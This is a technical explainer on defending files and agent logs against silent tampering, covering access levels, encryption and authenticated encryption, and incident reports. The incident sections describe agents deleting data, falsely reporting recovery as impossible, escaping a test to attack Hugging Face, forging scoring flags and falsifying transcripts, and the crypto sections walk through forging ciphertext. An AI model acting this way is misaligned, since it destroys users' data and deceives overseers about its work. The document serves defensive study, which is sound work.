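# Protecting files and logs from undetected changes by an AI agent on the same machine

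## What a silent change is and what can be done about it

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer through tools such as a shell that runs typed commands, a file editor and a network connection. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". People use agents to write software, sort documents and administer machines. To do this work, an agent needs write access to files that matter to somebody, and it often has write access to the log of its own actions too.

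A silent change occurs when data is altered, deleted or invented without anyone responsible for it finding out. Most defences against this are older than AI agents. They include file permissions, encryption, file fingerprints, logs that make later edits visible, and copies on another machine.

### A typical set-up

When a user starts a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI from a terminal in a project folder, the program that starts is the harness. It runs in a loop, which Pirch and colleagues write out as an algorithm. The harness builds a list of messages from its standing instructions and the user's request and sends the list to the model. It appends the model's reply, runs any tool the reply calls for, appends the tool's output, and sends the updated list back to the model. This repeats until the model finishes or the harness reaches a maximum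 number of steps. A copy of those messages on disk usually serves as the record of the run.

Operating systems grant permissions to accounts. The harness and every command it starts run under the user's account, so the agent has no identity of its own and, without further restrictions, can change whatever the user can change. The user's requests, tool output and the contents of downloaded files can all lead to actions with the user's full authority. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), named after a processor's most privileged mode, compared agents with 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found no counterpart for 65 of them, most of which were protections.

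The agent can also change the log. Claude Code writes a transcript of each session into a hidden folder in the user's home directory, and Anthropic states in its documentation that the transcripts are plain text, protected only by file permissions. They contain whatever passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and pasted text. File permissions keep one account out of another's files, but here the user, the harness and the agent share an account, so the permissions don't stop the agent from editing the transcripts. In an operating system, the kernel, the privileged core, writes the audit trail, and the program under audit cannot edit it. Li and colleagues point out that a coding agent's transcript has no such separation, and agents have tampered with their records.

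### Five kinds of manipulation

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to tidy a folder of invoices and email customers whose payments are late. Five things can go wrong with the data.

- Altering: the amount on an invoice changes from 1,200 to 2,100, while the file keeps its name and place.
- Deleting: an invoice disappears from the folder, or a line disappears from the log.
- Rolling back: last month's customer list replaces this month's. Everything in the old list was once correct, and any signature on it still checks out.
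- Omitting: the agent sends four reminders and the log holds three.
- Fabricating: the log contains an entry for a backup that never ran.

Deleted and omitted entries look the same to a reader of the log, but a deleted entry may have left a trace elsewhere, while an omitted entry never existed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) uses an example similar to the reminders, in which an agent's log records three emails and an independent mail gateway records four. The agent's log alone could not show whether the fourth email was sent, because it would be the same either way.

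Fabrication can take a mild form that involves no forger, as when an agent reports that it ran a command but did not. Li and colleagues describe such an operation as claimed but not performed. Database engineers use the term "rollback" for a deliberate return to a safe earlier state. In the security problem, somebody uses the same operation to pass off an old version as the current one.

Any of the five can come from a mistake, as when a clean-up command matches more files than the agent expected. They can also come from malicious instructions in text that the agent read, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the agent may change a record to reach a goal, for instance when a task counts as finished only once the log contains no errors. The protections apply in all three cases because they work on files and processes, whatever the reason for the change. They must be stronger against deliberate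 changes, because an agent that changes a record on purpose may also hide the change.

### Confidentiality, integrity, completeness and availability

Data is confidential if only its intended readers can read it. It has integrity if it has not changed since a given moment. A record is complete if it contains every event it should. Data is available if the people who need it can access it when they need it.

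People tend to expect one of these properties from a tool that provides a different one. A notice in a locked glass case has integrity but no confidentiality. If an agent deletes an encrypted log, the contents stay confidential, but an investigator can't use them. The log with three emails out of four may have perfect integrity, since nobody touched it after the harness wrote it, but it is still incomplete. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a system for recording agents' actions, lists completeness and integrity as separate conditions the system must maintain. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes earlier work for concentrating on making logs immutable and leaving open whether they stay complete and fast under real load.

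Logs can become unavailable even when nobody has tampered with them. By default, Claude Code deletes most transcripts once they are more than 30 days old, according to Anthropic, and a setting stops it from writing them at all. An auditor who looks for a transcript 40 days after it was written will probably find nothing.

Integrity covers only changes made since a given moment, when somebody takes a fingerprint or a copy of the data. Anything false in the data at that moment stays there. A log can therefore be unchanged, complete, available and confidential and still contain a fabricated entry.

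### Prevention, detection and recovery

Prevention makes a change impossible, or at least puts it beyond the agent's permissions. Detection reveals a change after it has happened. Recovery restores the correct data.

In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey distinguish detecting changes from preventing them. Their scheme protects a log on a machine that an attacker might take over, but they claim only that it detects manipulation. They write that no cryptographic method can prevent the deletion of log entries. Preventing deletion requires hardware that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Detection also requires the machine to communicate eventually with a trusted one, because a tamper-evident log protects its owner no better than an ordinary log if nobody outside ever checks it.

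Official and expert guidance now specifically asks for detection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) tells organisations that deploy agents to configure tamper-evidence and log protection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for logging that resists tampering by the agent systems themselves. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites a definition of tamper-evident audit trails that requires later modification, deletion or gaps to be detectable. Numbered entries make a gap easy to spot when entry 41 follows entry 39, but not when the harness never wrote an entry for an event, because the numbering then continues without a break.

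Recovery requires an older copy that the agent could not change and a way to check that the copy is good. Claude Code keeps snapshots of files, but it stores them in the same hidden folder as the transcripts, so they are useful after a mistake but much less so against an agent that edits the folder. Some effects cannot be undone by restoring a copy. Li and colleagues distinguish steps that a system can reverse, such as writing a file, from steps that it cannot, such as sending an email. Recovery also depends on detecting the change in time. If nobody notices the wrong amount on the invoice, the correct version may drop out of the archive after enough nightly backups.

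### The basic cryptographic tools

Five tools appear in almost every scheme for protecting files and logs, and Schneier and Kelsey's scheme uses all five. For each tool, it helps to ask who can produce its output, because an agent that can produce it can also forge it.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters that begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. But a hash function uses no key, so anyone can compute a fingerprint, including an agent that has just changed the file. A fingerprint stored next to a file will catch an accidental edit, but not a change by someone who also replaces the fingerprint.

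A message authentication code, or MAC, is a tag computed from the data and a secret key. A person or program with the same key checks the tag by computing it again and comparing the two. The usual kind is HMAC, which combines a hash function with a shared secret key (Dang, *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, NIST). Without the key, the agent can still change the file, but it cannot make a matching tag. The weakness is that any machine that can verify a tag can also forge one, because both take the same key.

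A digital signature removes that weakness by using a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the data, and the checker uses the matching public key to test whether the signature is valid for that data. Anyone can have the public key, because it can't be used to sign. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly this data at some time, but not that the data is true or that no newer version exists.

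Symmetric encryption uses a secret key to turn readable data into ciphertext, which is unreadable without the key. The same key turns the ciphertext back into the original. This keeps the data confidential, but an agent with write permission can still delete the encrypted file or replace it with an older encrypted version without the key. Simple forms of encryption also do not reliably reveal changes to the ciphertext. Authenticated encryption addresses this by adding a tag.

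Public-key encryption uses the recipient's public key to turn data into ciphertext that only the recipient's private key can decrypt. A machine can therefore write records that it cannot later read. The method is slow on long data, so systems usually combine it with symmetric encryption. In the opening message of Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine generates a random key, encrypts that key with the trusted machine's public key, and uses the random key to encrypt the rest of the message symmetrically. It also signs the contents. The signature is necessary because anyone can encrypt with a public key, so the ciphertext alone doesn't show who made it.

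### Four levels of access

The effectiveness of these tools depends on what else the agent can access. Four levels of access cover the cases that matter. The machine's configuration determines the level, so the same model can be at any of them.

Level 1 means that the agent can write only in a working folder. This is the default for Codex. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that limits writes to the current workspace and temporary folders. The sandbox also keeps a few paths inside the workspace read-only, including the folder with the project's version history. Claude Code has an optional sandbox for shell commands. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that the sandbox's limits apply to whatever command the model runs, and that by default these commands can write only to the working folder, with a few exceptions.

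By default, however, the same sandbox lets the agent read nearly the whole computer, including the folder where users keep their login keys for other machines. So an agent at level 1 may be unable to change a log but still able to copy the secret key that authenticates it.

A path check inside a single tool is not enough for level 1. Li and colleagues tested Gemini CLI in the mode that skips approval prompts, where its file editor still blocks writes outside the workspace. In all five runs with a real model, the agent used the shell to write the file outside the workspace, and in four of them it had first tried the editor and been blocked.

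At level 2 the agent has the user's full rights. Codex has them when it is run with a command-line option that removes the sandbox. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks before its file tools write outside the project, but Anthropic notes that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that the product comes with no file restrictions configured. An agent at level 2 can reach the harness's log, the local snapshots and any key that the user can read without a password. It may also reach keys that are not stored in a file. Programs often keep secrets in environment variables, and Li and colleagues found that, under all three coding agents they tested, one process could read the environment variables of another process of the same user.

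Administrator rights (level 3) remove the protection that separate accounts give. The agent may have them because somebody started it as an administrator or because the machine lets the user run administrator commands without a password. *Securing Operating System Audit Logs*, by Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, describes how intruders with these rights kill the process that writes the log, delete and edit entries, and insert new ones to confuse an investigation. Metasploit, a toolkit for testing a network's defences, can erase audit records from several sources with a single command. Schneier and Kelsey point out that an attacker who controls the machine can make it log anything, so in any local scheme cryptography can protect only the entries from before the takeover.

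At level 4, the agent can also change records on the separate machine that stores them. An agent that can only send new entries is not at level 4, provided that the receiving machine blocks edits to old ones. Schneier and Kelsey assume a trusted machine on which no attacker can alter the stored logs, an assumption that fails at level 4. An agent can reach this level without passing through level 3. A cloud password in the user's home folder may be enough, if its account can edit the archive and the agent has network access. An administrator who checks only local permissions will then place the agent at level 2, even though it can also rewrite the remote copy.

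## What agents have done to files and to records of their actions

Most publicly known cases of agents damaging data were accidents. An agent with broad permissions deleted something its user needed, and sometimes also gave a false account of what had happened or what could be recovered. Evidence that agents take an interest in altering the records of their own actions is newer and comes mostly from one incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

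### Deleted files and databases

In July 2026, Codex users reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted their files. OpenAI investigated a handful of these reports, and Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux's explanation. Most of the deletions happened when users ran Codex with full access, without the sandbox or automatic review of risky commands. The model tried to define a temporary folder by changing HOME, the environment variable that gives the location of the user's home folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This mistake is easy to make because a change to an environment variable lasts only as long as the shell process that made it, so a clean-up command in a new shell will use the original value.

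These agents ran at level 2, with the user's full rights. If the harness keeps its log in the home folder, as Claude Code does, a command that deletes the folder also deletes the record of the accident.

Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a software vendor's running list of incidents, includes a similar report about Google's coding tool Antigravity. In a mode that runs commands without asking, the agent tried to clear a project's cache and erased the user's entire D: drive.

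PocketOS, which manages data for car rental firms, lost its production database in April 2026. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding assistant Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By the agent's own account, it was trying to fix a credential mismatch and deleted a storage volume that it took to be part of the test environment. The volume also held the live data. Crane wrote that the cloud provider then deleted the backups too, and the company had to go back to a three-month-old copy. The company lost current reservations and all newly created customer profiles.

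The agent sent the deletion request through the API of Railway, the cloud provider, so it must have had access to a credential that allowed it to delete production data. Limits on local writes would not have prevented the deletion. The backups were also lost, which shows that a backup helps only if the accident that destroys the original does not also destroy the backup.

### False reports

An earlier deletion, in July 2025, became widely known largely because of what the agent told its user. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application on Replit, a platform whose agent writes the code and manages the database. By his account on X, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, while he had forbidden any changes. The agent told him that restoring the database to an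 earlier state was impossible, but Lemkin tried it and got the data back. He also reported that the agent had invented a database of about 4,000 people who did not exist. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced a separation between development databases and live ones.

The false claim about the rollback could have done more damage than the deletion, because Lemkin might have given up on recoverable data if he had believed it. It is hard to tell whether the agent was deceiving him, since language models also confidently state things they have not checked. Either way, the claim could mislead him without anyone tampering with a log, because he was relying on the agent to report the state of a system he could have inspected himself.

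The PocketOS agent, by contrast, wrote a long confession in which it listed the rules it had broken and blamed itself for guessing. Gizmodo's writer points out that a chatbot can't confess and that nobody should expect it to assign fault accurately. A model writes such an explanation the same way it writes any other reply, from the text in its context. That text apparently included an instruction in capitals never to guess, which the confession quotes. So the confession is weak evidence about the cause, though it sounds frank and may be right.

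### Tampering by the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. The transcripts include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

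The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. An agent proves success by submitting a flag, a piece of data it should be able to get only through the attack. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task. Roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, managed to exchange messages and began looking for other ways to pass.

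Within hours, the agents worked out how the test used an HMAC to generate its flags, so they could compute the flag for any task. But they had concluded from a published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer, the program that grades them, would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way. This gave them a reason to care about what their transcripts contained, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put this check in place.

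At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. METR thinks this is an underestimate, because the automated classifier that searched the transcripts seems to have applied the criterion narrowly. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other kinds of interference with the scorer.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents falsified tool calls, so the command or output in the transcript does not match what happened on the machine. In one, a command that should have printed REAL appears to have printed SPOOFTEST. All the falsifications METR found were small, easily recognised tests like this one. The researchers also looked for subtler cases, and for agents that had falsified many calls to reach some further goal, but found none. The figure of 96 is a minimum, because careful falsification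 would be harder to find and the classifier missed several cases that the researchers found in other ways. METR's main argument against there being many more undetected cases is that tampering that removes all evidence of itself would be far more sophisticated than these tests, and that attempts of intermediate quality would probably have turned up.

If an agent's transcript already showed the flag from the forbidden route, the agent could not hide this by falsifying a new entry. It had to change an older one, and METR saw no agent succeed at this by July 13, the last day it examined. Many tried by editing or deleting log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, which a different mechanism had produced. The agents usually recognised this problem, and one wrote that the log it could modify was "Not source of truth".

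For log design, the contrast between these two results matters more than the percentages. Keeping the authoritative record elsewhere prevented agents that were trying hard to rewrite it from doing so, at least for those few days, but did not stop them from feeding false output into it.

#### The stated motive

In every case METR saw where agents reasoned in writing about manipulating transcripts, their target was the automated scorer, not people. The agents also reasoned very often about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Reasoning about hiding from humans was rare and weak. The clearest examples were harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious changes they submitted to Hugging Face. No agent tried to inform anyone, though a search of all the transcripts found three to six that considered alerting a human.

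This finding is somewhat reassuring about the agents' goals, but less so about the records, because an entry that an agent falsifies to fool a scorer will mislead a human investigator just as well. The finding also depends on what the agents wrote in their chain of thought. METR noticed that they seemed unconcerned about a scorer reading it, which makes it more credible as evidence, but some motives may never have appeared in it.

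METR says it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, because there were over a thousand very long transcripts. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Another summarised an agent's malicious submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR says it cannot rule out deliberate misrepresentation. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information, although METR states that the report discloses any removals important to its conclusions.

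#### Forged messages among the agents

Anyone could post to the agents' shared message board under any name, and on July 13 one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents responded by introducing digital signatures. METR counted at least 19 agents that posted public keys and 429 signed messages by the end of that day. The signatures let an agent prove that it had first claimed a name, but not that the claim was legitimate. In at least one case, an agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

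### OpenAI's account of its own logs

OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident the same day as METR. OpenAI confirmed that the models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs so that the evaluator would not notice the cheating. According to OpenAI, none of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Like METR, the company found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

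This statement and METR's finding that agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts can both be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after the system had written it. The log would then have correctly stored a false output from the tool. OpenAI does not say this explicitly, so this reading is a guess. The distinction matters in practice because a hash or signature over such a transcript would still check out, even though the recorded output was false.

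OpenAI also describes an earlier case from training in which changing a record was part of the task. An agent had to publish a post on a local social media site, and the instructions required the post's "updated" time to show a particular date and hour. The site's interface had no function for setting the time, so the agent explored its environment, obtained administrator rights and changed the recorded time directly. It received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone, and it arguably did what it was told, but readers can normally rely on a post's time because the author cannot choose it.

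### Missing traces on public websites

A third investigation used only publicly available data, without any transcripts. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, spent 48 hours studying what OpenAI agents did on the websites of the Australian government and other organisations between March and September 2026. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) concluded that the agents had probably started with ordinary research tasks, such as looking up health statistics, and had used outside web services to get around the limits of their sandbox. Some of these methods left records erased or inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data.

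Press coverage of this incident claimed more than the evidence supports. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* describes the agents' use of private accounts on a web analysis service, which kept their searches out of public view, and temporary mailboxes, one of which was set to delete itself after 48 hours. The article also reports that Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents had covered anything up deliberately. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, Asymmetric co-founder Pippa Thompson called deliberate concealment possible, but the company could not rule out that the constraints of a test had led the agents to these tools.

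At least some of this has an innocent explanation. Agents that want an account on a website need an address for the confirmation email, and disposable mailboxes are convenient for that. These mailboxes expire regardless of the user's intent. Records can also disappear through ordinary website upkeep. Majid and colleagues reproduce a message in which an agent asked for Australian prescription data on a public wiki, and a wiki administrator later deleted the original. An investigator would need the agents' reasoning from the time to determine their intent, and OpenAI is most likely to have it.

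### Frequency in ordinary use

None of these numbers can be used as a rate for everyday work. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, but METR's dataset consists almost entirely of agents that had found the message board, so the 7% is a share of an unusual group. Instructions for falsifying tool calls were circulating on that board. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The tasks also made cheating more likely. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among these 198.

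OpenAI reports that the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside their task can fall to less than 1% of its previous level when the same kind of evaluation runs with the harness and standing instructions of the commercial Codex product. The company's experiments were preliminary and measured break-ins, not changes to records, but they suggest that the test conditions explain a good deal of what happened in July. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, reports that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. It warns against reading this as a failure rate for commercial products, since the institute had allowed internet access and some safeguards were off.

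The rate of accidental deletions can't be calculated, because nobody has published how many sessions the handful of Codex reports were drawn from. Crane and Lemkin are known because they wrote about their losses in public, and dramatic failures are more likely to be reported this way. A user who loses a home folder will notice the same day, but a changed amount in one invoice out of several hundred may never be noticed. The lack of well-documented cases of such small changes is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

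People can notice an agent's behaviour weeks before they recognise how serious it is. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others, and the company's own chronology supports this. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym evaluation, and the staff on call decided that the run could continue. The attack on Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

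In September, The Express Tribune (2026) reported, based on data reviewed by Reuters, that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who had identified 18 such sites himself, said it was "almost certain" that more was going on that nobody knew about. Such cases are even harder to count because, according to the Eurasia Review article, companies and governments have no common international record for reporting failures and near misses in a comparable form.

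## Encryption at rest and where the key is kept

Encryption at rest stores data as ciphertext and decrypts it only for use. Its main purpose is to protect data on a lost or stolen device. Unlike a thief, an agent works on the machine after the owner has unlocked it. Whether encryption limits the agent depends on which keys the agent can read and which programs will use a key on its behalf.

### Full-disk encryption on a running machine

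*Guide to Storage Encryption Technologies for End User Devices* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Sexton, 2007) explains how a computer with full-disk encryption starts. Normally, a small reserved area of the disk determines which operating system the computer loads. The encryption software changes this area so that the computer first runs a login program, which requires a password or other proof of identity. If the user passes, the software decrypts the code that loads the operating system, and then the operating system's files as the computer needs them. From then on, it decrypts each sector (the smallest unit the drive can read, often 512 bytes) when a program reads from it and encrypts it when a program writes to it. Newer computers start somewhat differently, but their disk encryption does the same work in the background.

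Suppose the bookkeeper's agent changes an invoice from 1,200 to 2,100 on such a machine. The only check is the operating system's file permission check, which the agent passes because it runs under the bookkeeper's account. The encryption software decrypts the file for the agent. When the agent saves the change, the software encrypts the new amount with the correct key and writes it to the disk. The agent doesn't need the key or even need to know that the disk is encrypted.

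Scarfone and colleagues write that full-disk encryption gives no protection once the device has booted, and they rate it as no help against malware or insiders. It protects the disk only while the machine is off, when no agent is running on it. Some drives encrypt data in their own hardware, which keeps the key out of the computer's memory, where malicious software might find it. This makes little difference to an agent, because the drive still decrypts whatever the agent reads.

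### Encrypting single files

File encryption can do more, because different files can have different keys and the user can leave some files locked. The Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)* describes one such system. A program gives the kernel a master key for a folder. For each new file in the folder, the kernel generates 16 random bytes and combines them with the master key to derive a separate key for that file. Different folders can have different master keys, so the bookkeeper could lock last year's accounts while the agent works on this year's.

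Without the master key, the agent can't read the encrypted accounts or write a believable new amount into them, though it may still be able to delete them. Administrator rights don't help it read them if the key stays off the machine the entire time the agent has those rights. Encryption with the key kept elsewhere is one of the few protections that still work at level 3.

Encryption stops protecting the folder when somebody unlocks it. Once a user has added the key, fscrypt no longer hides the contents from other users on the machine, and only the ordinary file permissions control access. The documentation explains that while the key is loaded, the data is protected by the correctness of the kernel, not by the mathematics of encryption, so a special check for encrypted files would mostly duplicate existing checks. If the bookkeeper opens the old accounts in one window while the agent runs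 in another under the same user account, the agent can read and change them.

Locking the folder again can leave keys and decrypted data in memory. The kernel can wipe the master key from its own memory, but it keeps the keys of files that are still open, and it cannot erase copies of the master key that other programs have made. Parts of decrypted files may also remain in memory that the kernel has freed. The bookkeeper should therefore close the programs that use the folder before locking it, and lock it before starting the agent.

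Many products unlock encrypted files automatically when the user logs in, which is convenient but leaves the files open before anyone starts an agent. Scarfone and colleagues suggest encrypting only the files that need it, and compare encrypting 10 sensitive files with encrypting a whole volume that holds those 10 and 1,000 others. The more files are unlocked together, the sooner the user will have to unlock them for an ordinary task.

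Plaintext can also survive outside the encrypted files. When a user encrypts an existing file and deletes the original, the deleted data may stay on the disk until something overwrites it. If the agent read the file earlier, its contents may still be in the harness's transcript.

### Changing ciphertext without the key

An agent can often write to an encrypted file that it can't read, such as an encrypted backup or archive in an ordinary folder. The type of encryption determines whether a change to the ciphertext turns the file into gibberish.

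AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, turns one block of 16 bytes into another using a secret key. In counter mode, AES encrypts a series of counter values rather than the file itself, and the results form a key stream, a sequence of bytes that looks random. The program combines the key stream with the plaintext through XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. A second XOR with the same key stream restores the plaintext, so decryption is the same operation as encryption.

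*Using Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) Counter Mode With IPsec Encapsulating Security Payload* (Housley, 2004) specifies this mode for network traffic and includes examples for testing software. The key stream in the first example begins with the bytes B7 60 33 in hexadecimal. Suppose a file encrypted with this key stream begins with the amount "100". Computers store the digits 0 to 9 as the bytes 30 to 39, so "100" is 31 30 30.

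| Step | First byte | Second byte | Third byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext "100" | 31 | 30 | 30 |
| Key stream | B7 | 60 | 33 |
| Ciphertext (plaintext XOR key stream) | 86 | 50 | 03 |
| Attacker's change | 08 | 00 | 00 |
| Changed ciphertext | 8E | 50 | 03 |
| Decrypted text "900" | 39 | 30 | 30 |

The attacker needs only the ciphertext and the number 08, which is the XOR of 31 (the digit 1) and 39 (the digit 9). In general, if p is a plaintext byte, k the key-stream byte and d the attacker's change, the ciphertext is p ⊕ k, where ⊕ stands for XOR, and the attacker changes it to p ⊕ k ⊕ d. Decryption removes k and leaves p ⊕ d, so the attacker never has to know k.

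The attacker must know where the amount is and which digit is there now. If the amount had begun with a 2, the same change would have turned the 2 into a colon. An agent often knows both the position and the digit, because invoices follow a template and the agent may have written the file itself. Changing 1,200 to 2,100 takes an XOR with 03 on each of the first two digits. The rest of the file decrypts as before, so a reader sees a normal invoice with a different amount.

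Housley calls it trivial to forge ciphertexts in this way and requires every implementation to add an authentication function such as an HMAC. He says that omitting it is as catastrophic as using the same key stream twice. If two files share a key stream, the XOR of their ciphertexts equals the XOR of their plaintexts, so anyone who knows one file can work out the other.

Disk encryption usually avoids the simple form of this attack. By default, fscrypt encrypts file contents with AES in XTS mode, where changing any part of the ciphertext scrambles the 16-byte block that contains it. The attacker can't choose the resulting plaintext, but fscrypt doesn't reject the damaged block, so the program that opens the file reads it as ordinary data. According to the Linux kernel documentation, fscrypt does not guarantee authenticity if somebody manipulates the storage while the system is offline. It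 doesn't support authenticated encryption because the ciphertext would be longer than the plaintext, which is hard to accommodate in a file system.

A user can also interfere with encrypted files without changing the ciphertext, as was possible in an older version of fscrypt. That version did not check whether a master key was correct, so a user with only read access to somebody else's files could supply a wrong key, and for a while the kernel would use it for the owner's access too. According to the documentation, this violates the meaning of read-only access. The current version fixes the problem.

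### Authenticated encryption

Authenticated encryption adds a check that rejects altered ciphertext. McGrew (2008), in *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption*, defines what such an algorithm takes in and returns. To encrypt, a program supplies four inputs:

- the secret key;
- a nonce, which is a value that the program must never use twice with the same key;
- the plaintext;
- associated data, which the algorithm authenticates but leaves readable.

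The most common algorithm of this kind is AES-GCM, which returns a ciphertext the same length as the plaintext, along with a tag that is usually 12 to 16 bytes long. To decrypt, a program supplies the key, nonce, associated data, ciphertext and tag. It gets back either the plaintext or an error called FAIL.

Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, gives the steps inside AES-GCM. The algorithm encrypts the plaintext in counter mode, exactly as in the example with "100". It also encrypts a block of zeros to get a secret value H. Then it lines up the associated data, the ciphertext and the lengths of both as a series of 16-byte blocks X₁ to Xₘ. Starting from zero, it XORs each block into a running total and multiplies the total by H, using a special multiplication for 128-bit blocks. The end result is

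S = X₁·Hᵐ ⊕ X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·H.

Finally, the algorithm XORs S with one more encrypted counter block, which hides S, and the result is the tag.

Suppose the agent again changes 86 to 8E in a file short enough to fit in one ciphertext block. Only the block with the lengths comes after it, so the formula multiplies the ciphertext block by H². A change d in that block alters the correct tag by d·H². The agent knows d because it chose the change, but it can't compute H without the key. If it leaves the old tag in place, the program computes a different tag during decryption and returns FAIL. A random guess at the 16-byte tag has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being correct.

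This protection fails if the program ever repeats a nonce. Two files with the same nonce have the same hiding block in their tags, so XORing the tags cancels it and leaves an equation in which H is the only unknown. An attacker who solves for H can compute matching tags for changes to any file encrypted under the same key. Dworkin calls the uniqueness of nonces almost as important as the secrecy of the key.

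The nonce also needs protection from the agent. McGrew advises programs that use a key across restarts to save the current nonce in permanent storage. If a program uses a counter for its nonces and keeps it in a file the agent can write to, the agent can set the counter back without seeing the key, causing the program to repeat a nonce.

#### Binding a file to its name and version

A valid tag shows that somebody with the key encrypted the file, but not that the file belongs where it is now. If invoices 17 and 18 share a key and the agent copies the whole encrypted file of invoice 17, including its nonce and tag, over invoice 18, the copy decrypts without an error because its contents are unchanged. The bookkeeper then sees invoice 17 under number 18.

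Associated data can prevent this swap. When the program encrypts invoice 17, it passes in the file's path and version number, for example "invoices/17, version 2". When it opens invoice 18, it passes in "invoices/18, version 4". The copied tag was computed with invoice 17's path and version, so decryption returns FAIL.

The program must get the expected values from somewhere other than the encrypted file. If it reads the version number from the file's own header, the agent can replace the whole file, header included, with an old version of invoice 18, and the check will pass. McGrew's specification leaves out protection against such replays, and the agent can still roll a file back unless the current version number is stored where the agent can't change it. Binding a file to its path also means that a legitimate program has to decrypt and re-encrypt the file whenever it moves or renames it.

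When decryption returns FAIL, the bookkeeper can't tell from that result what the correct amount was, who changed the file or whether a disk fault was the cause. An agent can make the whole file unusable by overwriting a single byte, so the bookkeeper still needs a good copy elsewhere.

### Encrypting to a public key

Public-key encryption seems to suit an agent's log, because the agent's machine needs only the auditor's public key and the auditor can keep the private key elsewhere. If the agent later starts following malicious instructions, it can't decrypt earlier entries to look for passwords or customer data, even with administrator rights.

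age is a tool that encrypts files in this way. Valsorda, in *age Plugins*, explains that a file can have several recipients, each of whom can open it with their own private key.

The encryption doesn't protect readable copies of the same entries, such as those in the agent's context or the harness's transcript.

The encryption also doesn't show who wrote an entry. The agent can delete Tuesday's file, write a different account of that day and encrypt it with the same public key. The auditor's private key will decrypt the replacement without an error. The tool's authenticated encryption doesn't prevent this, because whoever encrypts a file picks a new symmetric key for it, and the agent can do that too. The authentication tag only shows that the file hasn't changed since it was encrypted.

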